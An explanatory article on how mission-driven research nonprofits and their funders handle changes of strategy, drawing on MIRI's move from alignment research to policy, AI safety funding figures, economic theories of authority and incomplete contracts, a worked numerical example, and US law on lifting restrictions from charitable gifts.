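# How funders and grantees negotiate changes of strategy in mission-driven research organizations

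## What has to be negotiated when a nonprofit research organization changes strategy?

Nonprofit research organizations depend largely on gifts and grants, which donors usually give to support a particular plan of work. When an organization concludes that its plan is wrong, it has to settle with its donors what happens to money they have already given, what happens to money they have promised, and whether they will keep giving. US charity law determines some of this, and the rest depends on what the two sides put in writing and how much each still wants from the other.

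The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on alignment, the technical problem of building AI systems far smarter than humans without causing a catastrophe. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of this research because its leaders had largely lost hope that it would succeed in time. MIRI (2024) told supporters that December that it did not know how many of the funders behind its alignment research in 2019 would also back the new work. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical, but if money proved harder to find, MIRI would have to change its plans drastically. It asked supporters to donate or to say if they were interested in donating, and treated their responses as an early sign of how far it could grow.

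The update mentions no donor with the power to forbid the change. MIRI had about two years of funding in reserve, so it could change strategy first and find out afterwards who would support the new one. An organization with smaller reserves, or with funding restricted to the old plan, would have had to discuss the change with its funders first.

### Mission, strategy and project

An organization's mission is the purpose it exists to serve, which its founding documents usually fix. Its strategy is its current plan for serving that purpose, and it can change while the mission stays the same. A strategy shift is a change in the main kind of work an organization does, such as a move from technical research to policy. Dropping a single project is a smaller change. For example, if MIRI had abandoned the book it was preparing in 2024 and had the same staff write articles instead, its strategy would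 have stayed the same.

A research organization can change its strategy substantially while keeping the same mission. MIRI's 2024 strategy update says its goal has always been for the long-term future to go well, and in particular for humanity to come safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organization in 2000, they tried to bring about such AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Between about 2006 and 2012, it mostly built communities concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. It moved to theoretical research in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy program in 2017, and later turned to policy.

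MIRI counts all of this as one mission. A donor who gave in 2000 to hasten smarter machines might have disagreed, since within a few years the organization regarded that aim as a mistake. Whether a change counts as a new strategy or a new mission depends partly on how broadly the mission was worded. Broad wording gives executives more freedom to change course, but it gives donors less assurance about how their gifts will be used. The distinction also matters legally, because changing the mission can mean amending the founding documents, and even then the organization may have to spend earlier gifts on the earlier purpose.

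### Who decides, and who can object

In a US nonprofit corporation, the board of directors holds the legal authority, and its members owe their duties to the organization and its charitable purpose, not to any donor. In practice, the executives usually work out a new strategy, and the board backs it, amends it or replaces the executives. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that Malo Bourgon moved from chief operating officer to chief executive at the time of the organization's strategy change.

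Donors have no vote, but they can stop giving, which is often enough leverage. A donor who attached a purpose to a gift can also refuse to agree to a different one. A state's attorney general, who enforces charity law on the public's behalf, can step in when a charity diverts money from its proper purpose. When a gift passes through a donor advised fund, described below, the charity that runs the fund can also decline to send it.

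Staff have no legal veto either, but a research organization consists mostly of its staff, and many joined to do the old work. MIRI printed one objection, from Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote to its strategy update. She agreed that communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium and long term, and wanted more empirical researchers. A reader who welcomed the change still wondered whether people hired for technical skill could do policy and outreach.

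Some limits cannot be negotiated. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charities from federal income tax, allows them only limited lobbying and bars them from election campaigns. MIRI acknowledged that this status restricted its policy work, and said that it worked with organizations whose legal form restricted them less. A research group that moves into policy may therefore face legal limits that did not affect its earlier work, even if every donor approves of the change.

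### What different kinds of money allow

An unrestricted grant, also called general support, is money the grantee may spend on anything within its charitable mission. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers grants financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, lists $1,607,000 to MIRI for general support, which MIRI could spend on policy, research or rent.

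A restricted grant is money the grantee may spend only for a purpose, or during a period, that the donor has specified. The same round included $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program. MIRI was the receiving charity for half of that money and could not properly spend that half on its communications team. Much of the round works this way, because many small groups have no charity of their own and receive their money through a host. The listed purpose is then "general support of" the group, which restricts the host but leaves the people doing the work almost completely free to decide how to use the money.

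A grantee earns a conditional grant only when it meets a stated condition, such as reaching a milestone or raising matching funds. The fund offered $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000 as a matching pledge, payable only as other donors gave. A condition on receiving money is separate from a restriction on spending it, and MIRI could use the matched money for anything within its mission. Matching pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in that round, so more than a quarter of the total depended on other donors.

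Grant conditions can also be tied to a particular plan. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new alignment research organization with a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. If Resolution decided that a small team would work better, it would have a weaker claim to the $52 million, so the change could cost it tens of millions of dollars even if nobody forbade it.

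A donor covenant is a promise attached to a gift that limits how the organization is run or lets the donor monitor it, beyond naming the purpose of the money. For example, a grantee might promise to consult the donor before replacing its research director. Such a promise can affect a change of strategy even when the money is unrestricted.

A donor advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity. A donor gives to the account irrevocably and then recommends grants from it. The charity, called the sponsoring organization, legally owns the money. If an engineer puts $200,000 of shares into a DAF and later recommends a grant to an alignment group, the sponsoring organization makes the grant, and the engineer is legally an adviser.

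Reserves are an organization's savings, and runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it is free to spend. MIRI projected $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024 and expected to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025. At $7 million a year, the reserves would last about 27 months. If donors had restricted $4 million of the reserves to alignment research, the balance sheet would still show $16 million, but the runway for a pure policy strategy would fall to about 21 months. MIRI held most of its reserves in stocks and bonds, and a good year in the markets was one reason its runway was longer than it had expected.

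### Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, depends heavily on philanthropy. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess that philanthropists had put less than $5 billion in total into the field by mid-2026. Yearly funding is rising steeply. The table gives rough figures for the larger private funders, taken from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in the summer of 2026. Many are estimates, and some money appears in more than one row.

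| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
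| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | Several funders, including Tallinn | $0 | $20M |
| Manifund | Donors using an open platform | $6M | $6M |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 2025 column and more than half of the next. Its own figures cover a somewhat different set of grants but show a similar rise. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on the way in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

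Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Other donors provided about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed across all causes in 2024, according to its chief executive, Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Their contributions more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Berger pointed out that these donors have their own causes and limits, so Coefficient cannot treat their money as interchangeable. When plans change, grantees may therefore need to talk to different people about grants recommended by the same staff.

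The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller, but it reaches many organizations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counted 89 recipients and classified 86% of the money as AI funding. Platforms and regranting funds are smaller still, and they let other people choose the grants. Lightcone Commons, which decided its first round in autumn 2026, lets funders join or leave at any time without committing anything in advance. That suits funders who want to follow new evidence themselves, but it gives grantees little to plan on. Others fund work on a chosen theme. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe.

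Governments pay for some of the work too. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, launched an international fund for alignment research in 2025 with about £15 million from itself and its partners.

AI companies contribute in several forms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a pool of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own Tinker service. Credits are a restricted form of support because grantees can't use them to pay staff, such as policy analysts.

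The largest sums may come from company shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company plans to dedicate 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity and works with providers of donor-advised funds. Little of this money has reached research organizations yet, partly because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health and animal welfare groups also hope to receive some of it.

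### Evidence that moves faster than a grant

Large grants in this field commonly run for two or three years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving wrote that one reason for urgency is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. If it does, a three-year grant signed today could outlast the situation it was written for.

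Part of the case for MIRI's own shift weakened about this quickly. MIRI cited the US Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums as part of its evidence for turning to policy, because Bourgon had found senators unexpectedly willing to discuss extinction. In March 2025, Berger named the same forums as an example of momentum that had come to little, and judged that policymakers had less appetite for AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. This does not prove MIRI wrong, since it expected policy work to be a long shot and had also lost faith in the alternative. But a two-year grant for policy work, signed in late 2023 because of those forums, would still have had half its term left when policymakers' interest fell.

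The evidence has also shifted in favor of technical work. Resolution justifies its $160 million by arguing that frontier AI systems can now make nontrivial progress on alignment theory, an argument that was hardly available when MIRI wound down its own research push. Resolution also says it may find evidence of why alignment is hard, so a funder of such work has to expect that the grantee may one day ask to do something else.

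Funders have shortened the time it takes to get a new grant. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, and Coefficient approved another grant, for $10 million, twelve days after the first conversation. When a new grant takes weeks, an organization whose current grant no longer fits its strategy can ask for another instead of renegotiating the terms. This works only if the funder agrees with the new direction. More than half of the listed money passes through one grantmaker, so a refusal there is hard to make up elsewhere.

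Funding depends on some of the same facts as the research plans. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the staff of AI companies have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance might be above 10%. Such a crash could change what safety researchers should work on and, at the same time, shrink the fortunes of the donors they would have to ask for money.

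## Why would a funder restrict a grant instead of trusting the organization?

Many funders restrict grants, even though unrestricted money is the simplest way to let an organization change its plans when new evidence appears before a grant ends. Some think they can see things about a field that no single grantee can. Others think an organization that accepts money for a stated purpose has made a promise, which it ought to keep even if it would now prefer to do something else. Supporters of unrestricted giving answer that the people doing the work usually know best what to do next.

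### Trusting the grantee

The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project, which urges foundations to share power with the nonprofits they fund, lists multi-year unrestricted funding first among its six practices. It tells funders to trust that nonprofits know best how to spend grant money, and warns against holding them to proposal outcomes that "may become outdated". Its *5 Myths of Conventional Philanthropy* (2024) describes inflexible funding as riskier than flexible funding because it may keep grantees from the most important work. A restriction can hold an organization to what it believed when it applied, even after it has learned better.

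The Call of Duty Endowment pays nonprofits to find jobs for US military veterans. Dan Goldenberg, who runs it, writes in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *My Organization Nixed Trust-Based Philanthropy. Here's What We Discovered* (2024) that it once made large grants without firm targets or regular reviews, and took almost four years to place its first 1,000 veterans. In 2013 it began choosing grantees by measures such as cost per placement and starting salary. It now gives them one-year restricted grants and verifies their figures every quarter. These grantees have placed 125,000 veterans, and their average cost per placement fell from more than $1,200 in 2013 to $618 in 2022. Through closer scrutiny, the endowment also found that a well-known nonprofit had misused its grant through financial incompetence, which surprised the nonprofit's other donors.

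It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the restrictions, because the endowment changed how it chose grantees at the same time. Picking the best performers from thousands of veterans' groups might have brought much of the gain even with unrestricted grants. Job placements also suit quarterly checks because a funder can count them, whereas a team working on alignment theory may have nothing countable to show for two years.

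Salehi's *What Critics Are Getting Wrong About Trust-Based Philanthropy* (2024) argues that critics mistake the approach for money with no strings attached. Trust-based funders still evaluate their work, over longer periods and with the grantees' help, and still look for trends across the organizations they support. Bridgespan's *The Trust-Based Philanthropy Conundrum* reports similar frustration with people who treat trust as all or nothing. This is a fair answer to critics who think trust-based funders are careless, but it leaves open who decides when funder and grantee disagree about the plan. Funders seem readier to endorse the approach than to give up that decision. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project's *Trust-Based Philanthropy Is Not on Trial* cites a 2025 study in which six in ten foundations embraced trust-based approaches. But in a study of MacKenzie Scott's unrestricted gifts,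 which IDR summarized, only 7% of foundation leaders said her example had significantly influenced their own grantmaking.

### Steering the grantee

*Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky, 2013) describes a spectrum from passive funders, who choose among other people's proposals, to active funders, who help develop a strategy or lead its development and then find partners to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky, who was then building the grantmaking program that became Open Philanthropy, had expected to be highly passive. In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2015), he reported that his team now saw a strong case for being active in certain ways.

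One reason to restrict a grant is that a funder who deals with every organization in a field can notice which kind of organization is missing and pay someone to start it. A funder may also spot a basic weakness, as the Sandler Foundation did when it helped the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, improve its communications. A funder may also prompt a grantee to be more ambitious. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had not thought of starting Open Philanthropy until Good Ventures showed strong interest in its work.

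Karnofsky also pointed out that investors and company founders usually share the aim of making money, while funders and nonprofits seldom agree fully on ultimate goals. He therefore thought it was often appropriate to support a grantee only if it prioritized a particular problem. This reasoning justifies a fairly broad restriction. For example, a funder who cares about AI risk could require the grantee to spend the money on AI risk but let it choose between theory and policy.

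Karnofsky himself raised the best objection, that many organizations want money badly enough to act against their own interests when an opinionated funder pushes them. If so, a grantee's agreement is weak evidence that the plan is good. He suggested separating weaknesses that a funder can help fix from plain disagreements, in which the funder should defer to a grantee with an informed view. He also preferred introducing grantees to qualified advisers to getting involved in their tactics. This is sensible advice, but it relies on the funder to tell a weakness from a disagreement, which an opinionated funder is likely to do badly.

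Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has since moved further toward the active end. It sees helping to create organizations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of AI safety projects. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from inside Coefficient, its investigators often steer and reshape the proposals they receive. The post also says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars idle for another year. *What's wrong with grantmaking* complains that active grantmaking takes time AI safety grantmakers don't have and assumes they already know someone suited to run the project. A busy funder may therefore shape a plan closely when it makes the grant, then have little time to reconsider when the grantee wants to change it.

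### Keeping the donor's promise

Defenders of donor intent, the purpose for which a donor gave, care less about who knows most. Philanthropy Roundtable's *About Donor Intent* calls it a moral issue and also argues that people will keep giving only if they trust recipients to respect their wishes. The Roundtable is a US network of donors, and its standard examples are large university gifts. Its *Protecting Donor Intent* recounts that Charles and Marie Robertson gave Princeton $35 million in 1961 to prepare graduate students for government careers, especially in international affairs. By 2002 the fund held $900 million, but fewer than one in five graduates were entering government. A forensic audit commissioned by the Robertsons' heirs put the misused money at more than $100 million, and the eventual settlement returned $100 million and left Princeton with the rest of the fund. At Ohio State,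 a $30.3 million gift from Michael Moritz was supposed to pay for 30 full law scholarships a year, but the university awarded between 12 and 16.

In both cases the university had spent the money on other things, without having found a better way to do what the donor wanted. A research group that drops a failing method to serve the same goal is in a different position, and critics of donor intent have such cases in mind when they complain of a "dead hand" enforcing outdated wishes. The Roundtable replies that recipients should honor a donor's principles but need not follow every detail.

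A donor's principles can be hard to determine after the donor dies. Sir John Templeton left about 1,000 pages of essays and books to guide his foundation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, but most donors leave far less. When the University of the Arts in Philadelphia closed in 2024, much of its $63 million endowment was for scholarships it could no longer award. A court agreed to divide the endowment among 12 institutions that had taken its students. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* reports that the family of one donor, Dorrance Hamilton, then asked for $37 million back. The family argued that Hamilton preferred private institutions and had chosen the university for its narrow mission. The university had proposed spending the money on its former students and on arts education, which also fits a reasonable reading of Hamilton's principles.

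A research organization with a living donor can ask whether the donor supports a change of plan. The two may still disagree about what the original gift was for, as Elon Musk and OpenAI did. Musk sued, and a jury rejected the suit as too late. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* treats it as a donor-intent case. Donor intent gives a grantee a strong reason to ask before moving the money, but no reason to stick to a plan that its donor would gladly see it abandon.

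Sometimes a funder restricts a grant because it has to follow its founder's wishes. At the Winthrop Rockefeller Foundation in Arkansas, four trustees sued six new board members and the former president, arguing in part that trust-based grantmaking violated the intent of the founder, who died in 1973. The Trust-Based Philanthropy Project calls the case a power struggle within the board. Whoever is right, a program officer may like a grantee's new direction but work for a foundation whose founder left instructions against it.

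### The agency problem and incomplete contracts

Economists describe much of this as an agency problem, in which a principal (here, the funder) relies on an agent (the research organization) whose aims differ somewhat from its own and whose effort and knowledge it can't fully observe. The problem can be worse in a charity than in a business, because a donor who pays for alignment research receives no product to inspect. A restriction limits the damage. If an organization's leaders would rather hire fundraisers than researchers, a grant for researchers' salaries stops them from spending that money on fundraisers.

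Nobody can foresee every possible discovery, so the two sides can't avoid the side effects of a restriction by writing into the grant agreement what the grantee should do about each one. In 2019, for example, MIRI and its funders could hardly have included a clause about how senators would talk about extinction in 2023.

The theory of incomplete contracts, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s, starts from the fact that an agreement can't settle everything in advance. A lot therefore depends on who has the right to decide when something unexpected happens. An unrestricted grant leaves that right with the grantee. Under a restricted grant, the original purpose stands unless the donor or a court agrees to change it, so in practice the donor usually decides how that money is used.

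### Formal and real authority

A party may have the right to decide and still have little influence on the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a principal and an agent at first can't tell several possible projects apart, and each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. If the funder is the principal and the grantee is the agent, the funder succeeds with probability E and the grantee with probability e.

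If the funder succeeds, it chooses its favorite project, which is worth B to it. If only the grantee succeeds, the grantee recommends its own favorite, which is worth a fraction α of B to the funder on average. The funder could refuse, but it has no better idea and some of the projects are bad, so it accepts. If neither side learns anything, nothing goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the funder can expect:

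EB + (1 − E)eαB

The second term covers the cases in which the funder approves the grantee's proposal without scrutiny. In these cases the grantee has real authority, although the funder keeps the formal right to refuse.

The grantee gets its favorite project only when its own investigation succeeds and the funder's does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The more the funder investigates, the more often it overrules the grantee, and the less the grantee gains from investigating. A funder who scrutinizes everything can therefore lead the grantee to stop looking for better plans. Giving the grantee formal authority restores its incentive to look, but the funder then loses control whenever the two disagree.

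Aghion and Tirole also note that an agent gains real authority, without any change in the formal rules, when the principal has too many agents to supervise, when a decision is urgent, or when the principal has a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. So its grantees probably have more real authority than their grant agreements suggest.

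A funder's formal authority also affects how much a grantee tells it. If their aims differ enough, the grantee may withhold information for fear that a well-informed funder will overrule it. If their aims are close, the funder's authority can encourage the grantee to share information. A research group that trusts its funder may say early on that its plan is failing, while one that expects to lose the grant may wait until renewal.

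This theory fits grants imperfectly. Aghion and Tirole wrote about hierarchies such as a board and its managers, but a grantee can often look for another funder. A grantee that gets most of its money from one source is closer to the subordinate in their model.

### Researchers' control over early-stage work

Researchers often care about choosing their own problems, and employers have to pay them more to give that up. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) builds a theory of research on this preference. It cites Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found substantially lower wages in jobs that offered some freedom over research or encouraged publication. In the paper's model, universities can hire scientists for less because they promise them control over their work, but some scientists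 then choose projects with no economic value. Companies can direct their scientists' work but have to pay them more.

Whether it is better to direct scientists depends on how far the research is from a useful product. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. Success at the last stage is worth the full $10 billion. After the first stage there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so success there is worth about $10 million. If directing scientists raises the chance of success at a given stage by one percentage point, that is worth $100 million at the last stage and $100,000 at the first. In their example a company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000, so at the first stage the extra pay for a single company scientist could use up the whole gain.

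Letting researchers choose their own projects has another advantage when a line of research branches. A company may put all its scientists on a project two stages from the market and ignore a more valuable one five stages away, because paying company wages through all five stages would lose money. Academics following their own interests would make some progress on both.

Much AI safety research is early-stage in this sense, which favors leaving researchers in control. But the argument rests on the cost of labor, and in the basic model the scientists' own choices are sometimes worthless, so it supports trust-based philanthropy less than it seems to. It also concerns individual researchers, whereas an unrestricted grant gives control to an organization's leaders. If those leaders decide to move from research to policy, a grant restricted to a particular research program may protect the researchers'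 freedom.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder is about to support an organization that proposes plan A, and the alternative is plan B. If the world is as both sides expect, A will be worth 10 and B will be worth 2. If the evidence turns against A, A will be worth 4 and B will be worth 9. There is a 40% chance that the evidence turns against A, in which case the grantee always notices and wants to switch to B. The numbers are invented, and the units could be anything the funder values.

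The difficulty is that the grantee may also want B when A is still better, perhaps because its staff are tired of A or have misread an early result. Let b be the chance that this happens when the world is as expected. The funder has three options:

- With a fixed restriction, the grantee must carry out A whatever happens. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.
- With a free hand, the grantee does what it wants. The expected value is 0.6 × (10 − 8b) + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6 − 4.8b.
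- With a consent rule, the grantee must ask before switching. Each request costs 1 in time and delay, and the funder always judges correctly. The expected value is 0.6 × (10 − b) + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 − 0.6b.

Let b be the chance that the grantee would wrongly abandon a good plan. The free hand does better than the fixed restriction when b is below about 0.42, so even a fairly unreliable grantee does better with freedom than with a rigid plan. The free hand does better than the consent rule only when b is below about 0.095.

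These results assume that the funder never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it answers any request wrongly with probability m. Refusing a good request loses 5, because the grantee stays on a plan worth 4 instead of switching to one worth 9. Approving a bad request loses 8. The value of the consent rule falls to 9.2 − 0.6b − 2m − 4.8bm. The table shows the results when the funder is wrong a quarter of the time.

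| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed restriction | 7.60 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
| Free hand | 9.36 | 8.64 | 7.20 |
| Consent, funder always right | 9.17 | 9.08 | 8.90 |
| Consent, funder wrong a quarter of the time | 8.61 | 8.34 | 7.80 |

With this less reliable funder, a free hand is the best option whenever b is below 0.3. The kind of mistake the funder makes also matters. A funder who refuses every request gets 7.2 − 0.6b, which is worse than a flat prohibition because the grantee still spends time asking. A funder who approves every request gets the results of a free hand, reduced by the time the grantee spends on requests.

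Aghion and Tirole's point about initiative strengthens the case for freedom, because a grantee that has to ask permission may investigate less. If b = 0.2, the funder is always right, and the consent rule leads the grantee to notice only 70% of the time that the evidence has changed, the rule yields 8.60. That is slightly less than the 8.64 from letting a grantee who always notices decide for itself.

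Much of the dispute between trust-based and active funders is about the sizes of b and m. Someone who thinks grantees know most expects b to be small and m to be large, while an active grantmaker who has compared dozens of organizations expects to make few mistakes. Any of the three arrangements can respect donor intent, provided both sides agree to the terms at the start and the grantee keeps to them.

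### Evidence from art museums

If restrictions discipline managers, organizations with more restricted money should spend it differently. David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, tested this on US art museums in *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums*. He considers museums a natural test because many have large, ceremonial boards and specialist curators who know much more than the donors. Donors may therefore use restrictions to do some of the board's work of overseeing managers.

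After exclusions, Yermack studied 129 of the 242 members of the Association of Art Museum Directors. He ran regressions on up to 1,789 yearly observations, drawn from their tax filings from 1999 to 2013, and controlled for fixed differences between museums. Over the period, unrestricted assets shrank as a share of the museums' capital, while assets with temporary or permanent restrictions grew.

Museums with a lot of restricted capital tended to spend more on programs and less on administration. They also put about 45 cents of each dollar of cash donations into their endowments, but almost none of their operating surpluses. Yermack attributes this saving to donors who require museums to spend gifts slowly, though he notes that museums also solicit many gifts specifically for their endowments. Museums that received large permanently restricted gifts had steadier results but lower profit margins,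 which he links to their loss of flexibility.

This is decent evidence that restrictions change how managers spend money, but weaker evidence that they prevent waste. A gift for buying paintings counts as program spending almost by definition, and spending a lower share on administration doesn't make a museum better run. The study measures spending, so it can't show whether restrictions kept a museum from pursuing a better plan.

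Museums may also be especially well suited to restrictions, because a museum is unlikely to learn that it should stop collecting art. If the chance that the evidence turns against the original plan in the worked example falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the fixed restriction is worth 9.7 and the free hand 9.95 − 7.6b. The free hand is then better only if b is below about 0.03, compared with 0.42 before. A restriction that suits a museum could therefore be a poor choice for an AI safety group with the same quality of management.

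## What does a restricted grant forbid, and how can the restriction be lifted?

A charity's board can't vote away the restriction on a grant, even if every member thinks another use would do more good. In *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, the law professor Susan Gary finds that US courts explain the duty to honor a restriction in different ways. Some judges treat the money as if the charity held it in trust and others simply call it a restricted gift, but the charity has to comply either way.

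A fictional laboratory, set up as a US nonprofit corporation, studies interpretability, or what happens inside AI models as they compute their answers. It holds $1.5 million that a foundation gave it two years ago for this research. Its leaders now think the research won't produce usable tools in time, and they want to move into policy. Their legal options depend first on what the laboratory and the foundation wrote down.

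### What the wording decides

A gift for a specific purpose can create a duty that a court will enforce, while a gift for a charity's general purposes usually doesn't. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), the judge took this distinction from the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law, under which an outright gift to a hospital creates no trust but a gift to the same hospital for medical research does. OpenAI argued that Elon Musk had given his roughly $38 million for its general purposes. Musk replied that the terms of his gifts required OpenAI to stay open source and a nonprofit. The judge thought the evidence could support either view and sent the question to trial. The jury later rejected the suit as filed too late, so the terms of the gifts remained unsettled.

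Most restricted funds at US charities fall under the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). Every state except Pennsylvania has enacted a version of it. Under UPMIFA, only written terms bind the charity. An email counts, and so can board minutes or the charity's own appeal for money, if both sides knew or should have known the terms when the donor gave. The charity doesn't have to sign anything. In an example from the official comments, a donor's letter asks a charity to use a contribution for its projects on teenage depression. If the charity keeps the money, it has to spend it on those projects.

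For the laboratory, a few words in the grant letter could make a large difference:

- "In support of the laboratory's work to make AI safe" would let it spend the money on policy.
- "For general support. We are especially excited about your interpretability research" would probably let it do so too, because the second sentence expresses enthusiasm without limiting the gift.
- "For interpretability research" would rule out a policy program.
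- "For the project described in your proposal of March 3" could tie the laboratory to everything in that proposal, including the models it promised to study. It might then need permission even to change its methods.

Appeals to the public are harder to interpret. A federal appeals court refused to limit March of Dimes donations to the purpose featured in the campaign's publicity, because it saw no sign that donors had meant to stop the charity from changing how it operated (Brody 2004). A laboratory that asked crowdfunding donors to "help us open the black box" might therefore keep some freedom over how it uses the money, but one that promised to spend every dollar on interpretability probably wouldn't.

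A board can also set aside unrestricted money for a purpose it chooses. If the laboratory's directors moved $300,000 of general donations into an "interpretability reserve", they can move it out again, subject to their own rules and their duties to the charity.

### Asking the donor

Section 6 of UPMIFA sets out the ways to lift a restriction, and the easiest is to get the donor's consent. If the donor agrees in a written or electronic record, the charity may release or change all or part of the restriction without going to court or notifying the state's attorney general. The laboratory could ask to move all $1.5 million, or to move $1 million and finish its current experiments with the rest.

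Even with the donor's consent, the money must serve one of the charity's own charitable purposes, and the donor can't use a release to redirect the fund to another charity. According to NCCUSL's comments, this is because the gift was complete when the donor made it, so the donor keeps no interest in the money.

A program officer who replies "sounds great" may have no authority to change a grant, so the laboratory should get consent by letter or email from someone who does. If 400 people had given the money through a restricted appeal, the laboratory would have to ask each of them, and the gift of anyone who refused would stay restricted.

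A donor can also agree to changes in advance. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2009) expressly allows a donor to consent in the gift document to a later release of the restriction. Elsewhere, a donor can name a fallback purpose in the original letter. One sentence allowing the laboratory to move unspent funds to other AI safety work would have avoided most of the difficulties that follow.

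### Asking a court

A charity whose donor has died or refuses to consent can go to court under one of two doctrines. Equitable deviation lets a judge change restrictions on how the charity manages or invests a fund. Cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", lets a judge change the fund's purpose. In both cases, UPMIFA requires the charity to notify the attorney general. It doesn't require the charity to notify the donor, but NCCUSL recommends doing so where possible.

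Deviation has the more generous test. A judge may change a restriction if, because of circumstances the donor didn't anticipate, the change would further the purposes of the fund. New evidence seems to fit that description, and the laboratory might argue that the foundation's real purpose was safe AI and that interpretability was only a means. NCCUSL's comments do describe deviation as a change of means. Gary adds that the line between the two doctrines is unclear, and cites another scholar's complaint that judges can decide a case by choosing which label to apply. But UPMIFA limits deviation to restrictions on management and investment, and a restriction to one field of research is hard to describe as either. The laboratory's argument would be somewhat stronger if the grant letter began with a paragraph about preventing an AI catastrophe, and weak if it mentioned only interpretability.

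Cy pres requires that the restriction has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Gary notes that a charity may not be able to change purposes just because it thinks the new ones would be more efficient or do more good. Nonprofit Issues' *May Board change restrictions on endowment?* takes the same view of a board that just wants to do something its donor didn't intend. Interpretability research is legal and possible, and other groups are doing it. The laboratory's reason for leaving it is that policy now looks like a better use of the money, which isn't one of the four grounds.

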